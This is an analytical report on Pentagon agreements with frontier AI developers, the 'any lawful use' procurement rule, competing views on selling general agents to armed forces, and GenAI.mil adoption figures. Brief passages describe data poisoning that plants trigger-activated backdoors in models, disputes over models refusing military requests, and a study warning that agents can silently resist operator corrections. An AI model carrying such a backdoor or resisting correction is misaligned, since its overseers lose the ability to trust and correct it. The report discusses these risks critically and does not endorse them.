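The companies must also hold exercises in risk forecasting and "threat ideation", in which their staff try to predict the dangers of the next models. The stated aim is to help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". Engineers and policy experts from all four companies also take part in tabletop exercises, where people talk through how they would respond to an imagined crisis. Google's agreement additionally requires seminars on responsible AI and briefings on how adversaries of the United States use AI.

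Heidy Khlaaf, who had earlier criticized OpenAI's deletion of its military ban, objected to the forecasting. Khlaaf told The Intercept that developers' forecasts had so far offered little evidence and favored risks that suit the developers, such as an AI arms race. Khlaaf also said companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and wanted independent assessments instead. The objection is strong if the Pentagon relies mainly on the companies' forecasts and weaker if they are one source among several, but it is unclear from the published passages how much weight officials give them.

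On February 27, 2026, OpenAI signed an amendment that extended its agreement to classified networks. Under the amendment, OpenAI will also place engineers with the military to help government employees set up and use its system. The engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or a field such as cyber operations. OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that the engineers would have security clearances and that safety researchers would also be involved.

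Engineers matter more for agents than for chatbots, which anyone can use by typing a question. Before an agent can arrange vehicles for an exercise, engineers have to connect it to the maintenance database, decide which records it may read or change, and test what it does when a bridge is closed. They have to repeat much of this work for a command with different databases. The engineers are therefore a sign that the Pentagon expected to spend a lot of effort fitting general models to particular jobs.

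### What the government blacked out

Later versions of the agreements added deliverables, but the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also removed all the text of the "System Oversight" section in OpenAI's February amendment. The Google and xAI documents have no section with that name, but The Intercept had not yet received those companies' agreements for classified networks, so the difference may not be meaningful.

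The February amendment also has a section headed "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", but the government blacked out everything under the heading. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that another version defines these models as designed for national security, with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say that the final contract does not include the phrase about refusals. The heading is still good evidence that OpenAI agreed to test and refine special models for the Pentagon.

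These gaps limit what anyone can conclude from the papers. If the Pentagon ordered a specific agent, such as one that writes movement orders or sorts intelligence reports, the list of deliverables would most likely describe it, but the government removed the most relevant text from that list.

### New models within 30 days

On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy in which Secretary Pete Hegseth set two rules that affect every later purchase. One rule directs the CDAO to arrange a schedule with suppliers so that it can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth wrote that the department could not work with models "that are months or years old".

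After releasing a new model, a developer has to install it on a military-approved cloud service, and security officials have to clear it for the right impact level. Pentagon staff then connect it to their own software. Anyone running an agent on the old model should retest the agent on the new one, because a model that is better on average can still fail at a step its predecessor handled. Doing all this within 30 days leaves little time to fix a problem at any stage.

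Hegseth tried to meet the schedule by reducing the approvals required. The strategy created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. It also called for offices to accept one another's security approvals quickly, so that a product doesn't have to repeat the whole process for each new user.

The 30-day rule is a target and a way of choosing suppliers, so some new models may still arrive late. Hegseth made the rule a "primary procurement criterion" for models, so a developer that can't deliver updates quickly could lose to a rival with a slightly weaker model. The 30 days start at public release, so the rule doesn't cover models that a developer keeps for its own use.

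Getting a new supplier onto a military network has taken much longer than 30 days. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its internal portal to commercial AI models, in December 2025. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials announced the addition of xAI's and OpenAI's products on August 31, 2026. By then, OpenAI had held its Pentagon award for more than 14 months. Updating a model from an approved supplier should be faster, since much of the security work is already done, but this delay makes the 30-day target look ambitious.

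Hegseth also ordered program managers to buy AI systems with parts that other companies can replace without the main contractor's help. An office could then change the model and keep its databases, permissions and procedures.

### Any lawful use

Hegseth's other rule is that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract through which the department buys AI services. The requirement seems broad enough to cover contractors that resell a developer's model as part of their own product.

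Such a clause lets the customer use the model for anything the law permits, even if the developer's public policy forbids it. For example, a developer's policy might require a person to review every high-stakes decision. Where no law required that review, the military could skip it without breaking the contract, unless the two sides had negotiated a separate limit.

An any-lawful-use clause reverses Anthropic's 2024 arrangement of general bans with exceptions for selected agencies. Under the clause, the military starts with permission for all lawful uses, and the developer must get the military to agree to each limit it wants. The clause does not change how a model behaves, so a model trained to refuse certain requests may still refuse them.

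It is unclear whether the Pentagon put the clause into all its AI contracts by the July deadline. The clause became the central issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which wanted contractual bans on using Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

The two rules suit general-purpose models much better than finished products. A contract that follows both covers models that don't exist yet and uses that neither side has thought of. Two of the strategy's seven lead projects were also specifically for building agents: Enterprise Agents for office work and Agent Network for military planning and operations.

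### Seven or eight companies on classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". MLex's *US DoD announces agreements with frontier AI companies for classified work* (2026) listed seven companies: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), the morning press release named seven companies, and a few hours later the office of the Pentagon's chief technology officer announced on social media that Oracle had joined. News reports from that day therefore disagree on the number. The current version of the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names all eight.

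The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for information classified up to Secret, and what the Pentagon calls Impact Level 7, a name Breaking Defense describes as "semi-official". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) describes Level 7 as covering Top Secret and other highly sensitive information, which an agent operating at that level could read.

Of the eight companies, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX offer their own frontier models, while Microsoft and Amazon Web Services joined mainly as infrastructure providers. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that the Pentagon had deliberately signed up open-source developers, proprietary developers and infrastructure companies. Michael said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", which Breaking Defense took as a reference to Anthropic. Anthropic was not among the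 eight, although its model Claude was already running on classified networks through Palantir.

Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia, is the most unusual company on the list because it had not publicly released any AI model, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) noted in a July 6 letter to Hegseth. The Pentagon therefore had no released Reflection model to compare with competing products when it made the agreement. It may have seen unreleased work, or it may have wanted an American open-source supplier for the future. Warren asked what criteria it had used.

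The May announcement probably overstated how much was new. OpenAI had agreed in February to work on classified networks, and Warren's letter cites a report of a similar deal with xAI that month. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies were already on contract while others were still settling details. DefenseScoop could not establish which of the eight then had permission to operate on the classified networks. The Pentagon did not say when the models would arrive, or whether or how much it would pay the companies.

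Warren also requested the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether their terms were the same. According to the letter, the Pentagon had told Congress and the public almost nothing about the contracts beyond the phrase about lawful use. The announcement is therefore good evidence of which suppliers the Pentagon wanted, and for which networks, but it reveals little about what any of them had agreed to deliver.

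Lauren Kahn, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and formerly a Pentagon policy adviser, told DefenseScoop that access to several models would let users compare their answers and see that the systems work differently. Kahn expected the models to help mostly with paperwork, such as briefing documents, forms and talking points. That is more modest than the "decision superiority across all domains of warfare" in the Pentagon's announcement, but under both descriptions, one model would do many kinds of work.

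### Smaller and later purchases

In addition to the 2025 awards, US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in computer networks, gave OpenAI a one-year agreement for "AI platform training" in October 2025. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* shows a value of $3.5 million, all of it committed at once. By March 2026, the CDAO had committed less than that to OpenAI under an agreement with a ceiling 57 times as high. It is unclear from the short description whether the training was for people or for software.

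| Agreement | Date | Ceiling | Commitment in public records |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO and OpenAI | June 16, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,999 by March 2026 |
| CDAO and Anthropic | July 14, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 at signing |
| CDAO and Google | July 14, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 at signing |
| CDAO and xAI (as AIQ Phase) | July 14, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 at signing |
| Cyber Command and OpenAI | October 16, 2025 | $3.5 million | $3.5 million at signing |
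| Eight companies, classified networks | May 1, 2026 | Not announced | Not announced |

By September 2026, as the Pentagon moved its classified work to other suppliers, the refinement work seems to have led to early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models, which Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Tuned models make the 30-day rule harder to follow, because each time a developer releases a new general model, someone has to repeat the tuning and testing before the military version catches up. This gives the Pentagon another reason to keep paying for the developers' help.

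The military can also get models through contracts that are not specifically military. In September 2026, GSA, the federal government's central purchasing agency, announced discounted access to ChatGPT across the government, with agencies paying based on usage. Purchases through such arrangements could make military spending on general models harder to trace.

### What the Pentagon is paying for

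In the Pentagon's contract list of July 14, 2025, the entries for Anthropic, Google and xAI give no quantity and do not name a finished product. By contrast, the same list includes a Navy agreement to pay L3Harris $34,440,103 for 31 sets of bomb racks for a type of patrol aircraft, with 14 sets for the Navy, 14 for Canada and three for Germany.

Part of the contrast comes from the type of contract. Research agreements are usually vaguer than orders for parts, and a fixed-amount agreement normally includes agreed results, even if the public cannot see them. Some of the redacted deliverables could be complete tools for one job, but the visible parts of the documents mostly describe access to the companies' best models, repeated refinement, advice and exercises. The OpenAI amendment adds engineers on site. The January strategy made regular replacement of the models a rule for purchases. The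 Pentagon is most likely paying for access to each new general model and for help using it.

The contracts are therefore strong evidence that the Pentagon wants models that can do a wide range of tasks. They are weaker evidence that it wants agents with few limits, because the published passages do not specify how long an agent may run without human involvement or which systems it may change. An office could use the same agreement to build a simple summarizing tool.

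An arrangement like this is also harder to limit than an order for equipment. The Navy's bomb racks will do the same job in 2027 as in 2025, but if a developer's next model can work alone for days instead of hours, the military could receive that ability as a routine update, without a new contract or public announcement.

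## Four views of selling general agents to armed forces

The Pentagon's leaders want each new general-purpose model as soon as it comes out, with no conditions beyond the law. Anthropic and OpenAI want to sell to the military but would prohibit a few uses. Some researchers, lawyers and legislators would stop such sales, or restrict them tightly until an independent party has checked the products. Others, many of whom sell rival products, think armed forces would do better with smaller systems built for military work.

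These positions are closer than they appeared in the public disputes of 2026. Pentagon officials say they want safeguards, and most critics accept that the military will use AI in some form.

### The best models for every lawful use

In the Department of War's January 2026 strategy, Hegseth argues that because military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "speed wins". He mainly means speed of learning, where soldiers try a system, report its faults within days, and get a corrected version before the enemy has adapted to the old one.

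Suppose two armies each have an agent that arranges supply convoys. One army corrects its agent every month based on real use, and the other does so once a year. After a year, the first army may well have the better agent, even if it started with the worse one.

Hegseth then told officials they must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". He did not define "alignment". In AI research, the word means how closely a system's behavior matches what people intend, but in a passage about adoption rates it could also mean agreement among Pentagon offices. Under either reading, he was telling officials not to wait for perfect alignment before putting a system into use.

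He had made a similar argument in a November 2025 speech, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*. He said the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Acquisition risk is the chance that a purchase fails or wastes money. Operational risk is the chance that troops lose a fight, or their lives, because they lack something better. The argument rests on a bad contract being easier to undo than a defeat. It works well for a program that fills in forms, but less well for an agent that orders ammunition, because a faulty agent also raises operational risk.

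The strategy also makes the comparison hard to check. Hegseth ordered officials to measure how fast they deploy systems, how much people use them and how they affect missions, but the unclassified memo doesn't order them to count errors or harm. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* pointed out that the memo leaves out the ethical use of AI without canceling the older preference for human control over weapons. Commanders could therefore disagree about what still applies.

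When the strategy came out, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said "Speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Buying the same models as everybody else seems to help the Pentagon get them quickly. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to consumers and to the Pentagon on the same day, May 19, 2026, easily meeting the 30-day target. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, called the simultaneous release unprecedented and expected the practice to become normal. A year earlier, many vendors had planned to charge the government for new versions, if they planned to supply them at all.

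Michael's case for several suppliers grew out of a question that Anthropic asked Palantir after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, in January 2026. Anthropic asked whether the military had used its AI in the raid, and has described the question as routine. Michael took it as a sign that the Pentagon could lose access, and he imagined a fight in which "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" and left soldiers at risk, Fortune (2026) reported.

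The Pentagon could not easily switch to another model. Michael said in May that it had relied on a single AI vendor for classified work, and that connecting a new one to those systems takes a lot of effort. Washington Technology's *Pentagon will 'never again' rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026) reports his promise that the department would never again be "single-threaded" with any one model. If several models are connected, an office can switch when one supplier fails, raises its price or falls behind. Rand Waldron, an Oracle executive, said that officials wanted to replace Anthropic with four providers instead of one. Oracle gains from this plan because it sells the cloud services that would host those models, but the reasoning is sound for any customer that can't tolerate an outage.

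Having more suppliers would help the Pentagon less if they all refused the same uses. OpenAI lists the same two forbidden uses as Anthropic and adds a third. If the Pentagon wanted a model for one of those uses, it might have four contracts and still have to argue with several companies.

Michael also argues that it is undemocratic for a company to add its own restrictions, because nobody elected it to make policy. He told reporters in February that Congress passes laws, the president signs them and agencies write the detailed rules. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), he said "We want guardrails", provided they are "tuned for military applications". For example, an army engineer may have to ask how much explosive will bring down a bridge, and a model that treats every such question as a crime is useless to that engineer.

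The argument from democracy has force because few people would want a software company to overrule an elected government in wartime. But a company that declines to sell for a certain purpose doesn't overrule the government if the government can buy elsewhere, and Michael's plan for several suppliers is supposed to guarantee that it can. He has also vowed to use executive powers, including export controls, against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. A developer facing this threat is less free to refuse than the argument implies.

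On CNBC, Michael went beyond contracts and objected to the model itself. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" that describes how it wants Claude to behave, and trains the model to follow it. Michael said this leaves the company's policy preferences "baked into the model". Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic's 'Soul' Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* called his stance confusing, since the military was still using Claude. He is right that Anthropic's preferences shape the model, but the same is true of every supplier, because all developers train their models to favor some behaviors over others.

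### Selling to democracies with limits

The developers have made the fullest case for selling with limits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, began by agreeing with much of what the Pentagon says. He wrote that AI is of "existential importance" for defending democracies against autocracies, so Anthropic should supply it, and that the military, not a private company, makes military decisions. He also said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

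The limits rest on two further premises: that some uses of AI damage the democratic values the sales are meant to protect, and that some are beyond what today's models can do safely. Amodei named mass domestic surveillance as a use of the first kind and fully autonomous weapons as a use of the second.

The argument about surveillance directly counters Michael's claim that existing law is enough. The US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and combining millions by hand would take more analysts than any agency has. AI can combine them automatically into a picture of any person's life. Amodei concluded that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. The problem is more serious with general agents than with older software, because an agent that can search a maintenance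 database for forty vehicles can also search a location database for forty people if given different permissions and instructions.

Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons is milder than his objection to mass surveillance. He wrote that these weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that frontier models are not reliable enough to run them and the oversight they would need does not yet exist. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making such weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. Better models weaken the case against autonomous weapons but strengthen the case against mass surveillance, because they make it more effective.

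Anthropic also tried to answer Michael's fear of a refusal mid-operation, saying in a later statement that its exceptions concern broad areas of use, not operational decisions. A planner would know about such limits long before an operation began. This only partly answers Michael, because a model can refuse a request without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

OpenAI gave similar reasons for its February 2026 agreement. It said that potential enemies are building AI into their forces, so the US military needs strong models too, and that AI companies should work closely with democratic government. OpenAI also wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the developers, and it asked the Pentagon to offer all developers the same terms. It rejects the same two uses as Anthropic, and also high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens.

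The companies differ over how to make limits on military use effective. Anthropic wanted the contract to ban certain uses explicitly, even where the law permits them. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, tied its limits largely to existing law and policy, and put more trust in technical controls. It runs its models only in cloud data centers, screens requests with its own safety software and assigns staff with security clearances to the work. It reasons that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which a cloud service can't provide. That reasoning holds for a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed, but it is less convincing for a weapon that stays in contact with a data center.

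Each company has found a weakness in the other's method. OpenAI wrote that other developers had loosened their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. A written rule does little if nobody can see when the customer breaks it. But OpenAI's software can only block what OpenAI has decided to forbid. If its definition of forbidden surveillance follows the law closely, it will have the same gaps in the law that worry Amodei.

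Many employees want the same limits. The Bulletin reported that nearly 1,000 people at Google and about a hundred at OpenAI signed an open letter asking their leaders not to let their models be used for mass domestic surveillance or for killing without human oversight. The passage the Bulletin quoted does not ask either company to stop selling to the military, so it demands much less than Google's employees did over Project Maven in 2018.

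### Stopping the sales or confining them closely

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was a safety engineer at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021. She helped develop ways to assess the risks of its coding tool Codex, according to the institute. She bases her objection to the Pentagon contracts on engineering practice for systems whose failure can kill people. She told DefenseScoop that in this field an independent assessor has to confirm a maker's claims before anyone relies on the product. She said such tests usually take much longer than the Pentagon's schedule for the 2025 awards seemed to allow.

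In The Intercept, Khlaaf went beyond her complaint about conflicts of interest and called it a "subversion of democratic processes" to let developers judge risks with life-or-death consequences. Michael also invokes democracy against the companies, but he wants them to have no say in how the military uses a model, rather than in whether it is safe, as Khlaaf does. Her argument also counts against selling with limits, because the developer would write the limits and then judge whether its own safeguards enforce them.

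Another argument concerns security, and *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) sets it out in detail. Military buyers normally demand traceability, a record of where every part of a system came from and who worked on it. Developers can't supply this record for a general model, because they train it on huge collections of web pages and on ratings from large numbers of workers. An enemy could plant text on websites that a developer later collects, or get a job rating answers. The model might then behave normally until a particular phrase triggered a hidden fault. A military that installed the model would bring that fault into its own network.

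In the same paper, Khlaaf and colleagues warned that general models learn from information about ordinary people, which a hostile state could use to pick targets or follow individuals. They concluded that governments may have to separate military AI from commercial models altogether, which would rule out most of the AI agreements that the Pentagon signed with developers in 2025 and 2026. They relied mainly on researchers' demonstrations of attacks on models, so the paper is better evidence that a general model could be compromised than that anyone has compromised one in military service.

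Toh and Ayoub's report for the Brennan Center for Justice, *The Business of Military AI* (2026), focused on secrecy and testing. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks had called AI in national security a "double black box" because people can't see how the model reaches its answer and the public can't see how the government uses it. Toh and Ayoub argued that private contracting adds a third box. Vendors can invoke trade secrets, public databases say little about what a contract is for, and the Pentagon sometimes removes entries from them. The Pentagon's inventories of AI systems are secret, although it reportedly had more than 800 unclassified projects in 2023.

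Secrecy weakens Michael's claim that Congress, the president and the agencies already set the limits. Toh and Ayoub noted that courts almost never examine the conduct of war and that Congress often lacks the information and expertise to do so. A legislature can't close a gap in the law if it doesn't know what the military is doing. The developers may not know either. After a US airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, a reporter asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike, and he did not know, according to The Intercept.

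Toh and Ayoub reported that Hegseth had halved the staff of the Pentagon's main office for operational testing, which oversees 268 weapon systems, and ended its contractor support. They also found signs that vendors were filling the gap. In a 2022 review, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, found that contractors often left basic details of their algorithms out of required forms and that the Pentagon relied on them to monitor themselves. The Pentagon has also had Scale AI, which sells it language models, develop a framework for testing such models.

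One of the critics' examples shows how weak testing can waste time as well as money. In 2021, the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for headsets that overlay information on a soldier's view. The next year, auditors found that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would accept the device. Most of the soldiers who tried it reported at least one physical problem, and by 2023 the program had cost about $1.5 billion. The Army still has no working prototype that it wants to adopt. The critics see this as an answer to Hegseth, because they think early testing takes less time than developing a product that nobody can use.

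A human reviewer may not catch what the tests miss. Toh and Ayoub warned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own judgment, which gets worse when people are in a hurry. An officer who has signed forty correct movement orders from an agent will probably read the next one less carefully.

Frank Kendall, a former head of Pentagon purchasing, shares part of this concern. He sometimes encouraged the use of "other transactions", the flexible contract type used for the 2025 awards. But he told the Bulletin that they carry a risk of corruption, and that a badly written one makes it very hard to hold the contractor to account.

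Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) made similar points in her July letter requesting the text of the eight classified-network agreements. She wrote that a standard of "all lawful use" could allow abuse, because no law bans lethal autonomous weapons and the Pentagon regularly buys commercial data that includes information about Americans. Amodei had made the same point about data in February, but he wanted a contract to fill the gap, whereas Warren wanted Congress to see the contracts. She gave Hegseth until July 20 to say whether the Pentagon uses AI to choose targets, how it checks the results, whether any AI operates without human control, and how it compares rival models for a given task. She also noted that the only proof of success the Pentagon had offered was the amount of use.

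Of these critics, only Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that something close to an end to commercial sales may be necessary. Toh and Ayoub would keep the sales but require a larger testing office, public summaries of high-impact systems, time limits on waivers, and contracts that give the Pentagon enough data to audit what it buys. Groups such as Stop Killer Robots object more fundamentally to machines that "reduce living people to data points", but they focus mainly on weapons and say less about agents used for tasks such as booking fuel.

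The main weakness of this position is that it has no full answer to the argument about a race. Toh and Ayoub replied that rules build trust and so could encourage adoption. That may be true within the US military, but it doesn't settle what happens if a rival tests less, fields a working system sooner and gains an advantage from it.

### Smaller systems built for military work

EdgeRunner AI, a company founded by veterans, released an agent called WarClaw in 2026. It searches databases, interprets intelligence reports, collects information from the web, drafts briefings, and works with programs such as Excel and Outlook. EdgeRunner trains its models in the cloud on selected military material, with help from former operators. Customers can then run the models offline on their own machines, according to Washington Technology's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war*.

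Tyler Saltsman, EdgeRunner's founder, argues that large general models flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong, because the models come from a consumer market where makers want people to keep chatting. A commander with a bad plan needs to be told so. Citing tests in a paper he co-wrote, Saltsman also says that general models refuse most military commands. Submarines and special forces teams often have no link to a data center, so they can't use a cloud model. EdgeRunner says that people can audit what its agents do, and that the agents can't change their approach to a task without the operator's permission.

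EdgeRunner, which makes WarClaw, sells the alternative to the products it criticizes, so these claims need independent support. Its military partners include Special Operations Command and the Army school that trains special forces, and it is working with the Navy to put its software on submarines and warships. Some of these partnerships are research agreements, which are evidence of interest but don't prove that the product works better. The academic warnings that accompanied the launch also provide limited support. One study found dangerous behavior in agents built on Claude and on Kimi, a Chinese model, but it did not test WarClaw. Another warned that agents can absorb or resist an operator's corrections without anyone noticing, which applies to agents of every kind, including small military ones.

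WarClaw is also less of an alternative than it appears, because an army that replaced Claude with it would still have a general-purpose agent. EdgeRunner specialized the model's training and where it runs, but WarClaw still does many kinds of work, has access to databases, the web and office software, and is designed to run by itself. In range, access and length of action, it resembles a general staff agent much more than a homing drone or a report summarizer.

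Other sellers argue for narrower systems. Markoff, of the company Smack, told Defense One (2026) that models like Claude can't weigh competing goals or calculate which munitions must be where and when. An optimization program that searches through possible schedules is usually better at finding the best one, so Markoff's objection is strong against a language model alone. It is weaker against an agent that can send the problem to such a program and write the order from the result.

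Jason Rathje, a former Air Force purchasing officer who now works for the AI company webAI, told the same outlet that developers build frontier models to answer every kind of question for billions of people, while military organizations often need something tuned to their own work. Incomplete military records are also part of the problem. In Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025), a Scale AI employee said that a database may show that an aircraft changed its route but not why, because the reason was in a chat that nobody saved. Neither a large general model nor a small one can supply the missing reason, so this is a better argument for cleaning up the data, which is part of Scale AI's business, than for any particular size of model.

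There is less support from people with nothing to sell, and it is more qualified. Khlaaf and colleagues reported in 2024 that the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, had advised against commercial models for operational use because of their "inherent security vulnerabilities". Rathbun is a customer, so her judgment counts for more than a vendor's, although it predates the models and protected networks of 2026. A learning page from the Royal Australian Air Force states that general-purpose models do not meet battlefield requirements and that forces need AI that works at the "tactical edge", close to the fighting. The page is a brief summary for students and includes no test results.

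Khlaaf, the most prominent independent researcher on this side, supports only part of the case. She told DefenseScoop that commercial models are a much greater threat to safety and security than models built for the military. But in *Mind the Gap*, she and her co-authors warned that military-only models would still make mistakes and that an enemy could still extract information by studying their answers. Toh and Ayoub treat the matter as unsettled and want Congress to set up a commission on it. Independent researchers therefore give some support to separate models on security grounds, but little to the claim that smaller models do military work better.

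A specialized model has to beat the general models that come out while its makers are still collecting data and testing. The Pentagon seems to be trying a compromise with the military-tuned models that Vincent reported in September. An article published by AFCEA, an association for defense communications and electronics, recommended much the same approach for intelligence work, which is to fine-tune a strong general model inside a classified network. Waldron expects the military to end up with different models for code, supply chains and targeting. Most of these would be built from general models, so the Pentagon would still depend on the companies that make those.

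### Where the four views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts, starting with how armed forces actually use AI. A military that mostly summarizes documents gains less from the newest general agents, and risks less, than one that lets them plan operations. Another question is whether limits hold once a military customer has the model. If they don't, selling with limits amounts to selling full access. People also disagree about whether agents are reliable enough, which determines how much danger Hegseth is accepting for speed and whether smaller systems are any safer. The size of military demand also matters, because a developer can refuse a minor customer much more easily than a major one, and specialized suppliers need enough orders to survive. Finally, the four views have different consequences for restrictions on agents. A government that considers general agents essential to its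 defense will probably resist any restriction that covers its own forces, while one that believes bounded military tools can do the work would have less to give up.

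## Whether the armed forces use general agents or bounded tools

Nearly all the public evidence about how armed forces use AI is American. Most of the uses officials have described in detail are bounded. A person asks for a summary, a draft or a calculation and then reads it. Two efforts are moving toward general agents. Army Cyber Command is letting AI agents do parts of cyber specialists' jobs on a live network, and a planning system called Agent Network continuously searches intelligence systems for things a commander might want to act on.

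The Pentagon and its suppliers use the word "agent" for both a saved set of instructions that drafts award nominations and software that hunts intruders.

### How many people use GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini as its only model. In June 2026, Emil Michael said the number of people using AI at the Pentagon had grown from 80,000 in December to 1.5 million, and that they were using it "every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* therefore reported 1.5 million daily users.

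The number almost certainly includes everyone who had ever used the portal. Later that month, CDAO (2026) reported that over 1.6 million personnel "have used" it, and at the end of August MeriTalk reported 1.7 million "unique users" since launch. DefenseScoop had already reported 1.1 million in early February, so the next 600,000 took almost seven months. This slower growth fits a running total after most interested people have tried the portal once.

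The number of prompts also rules out daily use on that scale. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) cites a Pentagon post from May that reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts since the launch. That is about 44 prompts per person, or roughly 350,000 prompts a day. Even if nobody entered more than one prompt a day, at most 350,000 people could have used the portal on an average day, and the real number was probably much lower. Michael's claim would have required more than four times as many daily users three weeks later.

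In September, the Pentagon's top AI official said that GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). A weekly count is a better measure of regular use than a running total. But to reach this figure, the portal would have needed at least 300,000 new users in less than four weeks, and almost every earlier user would have had to return in the same week. That is possible, because ChatGPT and Grok became available on the portal on August 31, but the figure may instead count each person once for every product they used.

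### What the custom agents do

In March 2026, Google added Agent Designer to the portal. The tool lets people without programming skills build their own agents for unclassified work. A user describes a job in ordinary language and answers questions about it, and the tool writes the agent. Kelly (2026), in *Gemini for Government*, suggested using it for notes to read before a meeting, award nominations, and checklists that break a large goal into dated tasks. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* listed after-action reports, memos written from images, and apps that analyze financial data as examples.

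Pentagon staff built more than 103,000 AI agents in less than five weeks, according to an unnamed official in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks*. Some of the most popular agents draft after-action reports or "staff estimates" of what an operation would require. Users should review each draft before submitting it. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, publicly gave nearly the same number in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), so the figure doesn't depend on the anonymous source. Glassman also said that a short-staffed team used GenAI.mil to write a report to Congress in about a week, and he called the report the team's best in five years.

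The agents had recorded 1.1 million sessions by mid-April. A session is one person using one agent once, so the average was about 11 per agent. A popular agent may have thousands of sessions a week, so many others probably had only one or two in total. The official put current use at about 180,000 sessions a week, or fewer than two per agent. GenAI.mil had about 1.2 million users by then, so at most 15 percent of them used an agent in a given week, even if every session involved a different person. Most people seem to have been using the portal as a chatbot.

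Later counts of agents conflict badly. On May 1, the Department of War claimed "hundreds of thousands of agents". Two weeks later, the head of the CDAO told Congress that the platform had deployed over 60,000 (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). In August, a Google executive put the number at 100,000 in CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), while Defense One's Google-sponsored page *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies* gives more than half a million. The Pentagon's May post also reported 870,000 agent sessions, fewer than its official had reported in April. Even if the whole post was out of date and its prompt count came from early April, the average would be under half a million prompts a day.

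Differences between building, saving and deploying an agent may explain some of these gaps, but the Pentagon has not published its definitions. The counts are good evidence that agents are easy to make, but they don't reliably indicate how much work the agents do.

### The official who could not build an agent

In September 2026, an unnamed US official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil had "no API access" and no way to put the model inside an email inbox, and said, "I can't build agents". The official said they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. But a photograph in the same article shows the Pentagon's GenAI.mil task force teaching sailors to build AI agents in July 2026.

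The two sides probably mean different things by "agent". An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another, so a user can connect a model to other software and have it work through a list of jobs. Without an API, the user has to work inside the portal. Somebody used to commercial agents that open files, run code and send messages could reasonably say that a saved drafting assistant is not an agent. 9to5Google likewise compared Agent Designer to Gems, Google's consumer feature for customizing its chatbot.

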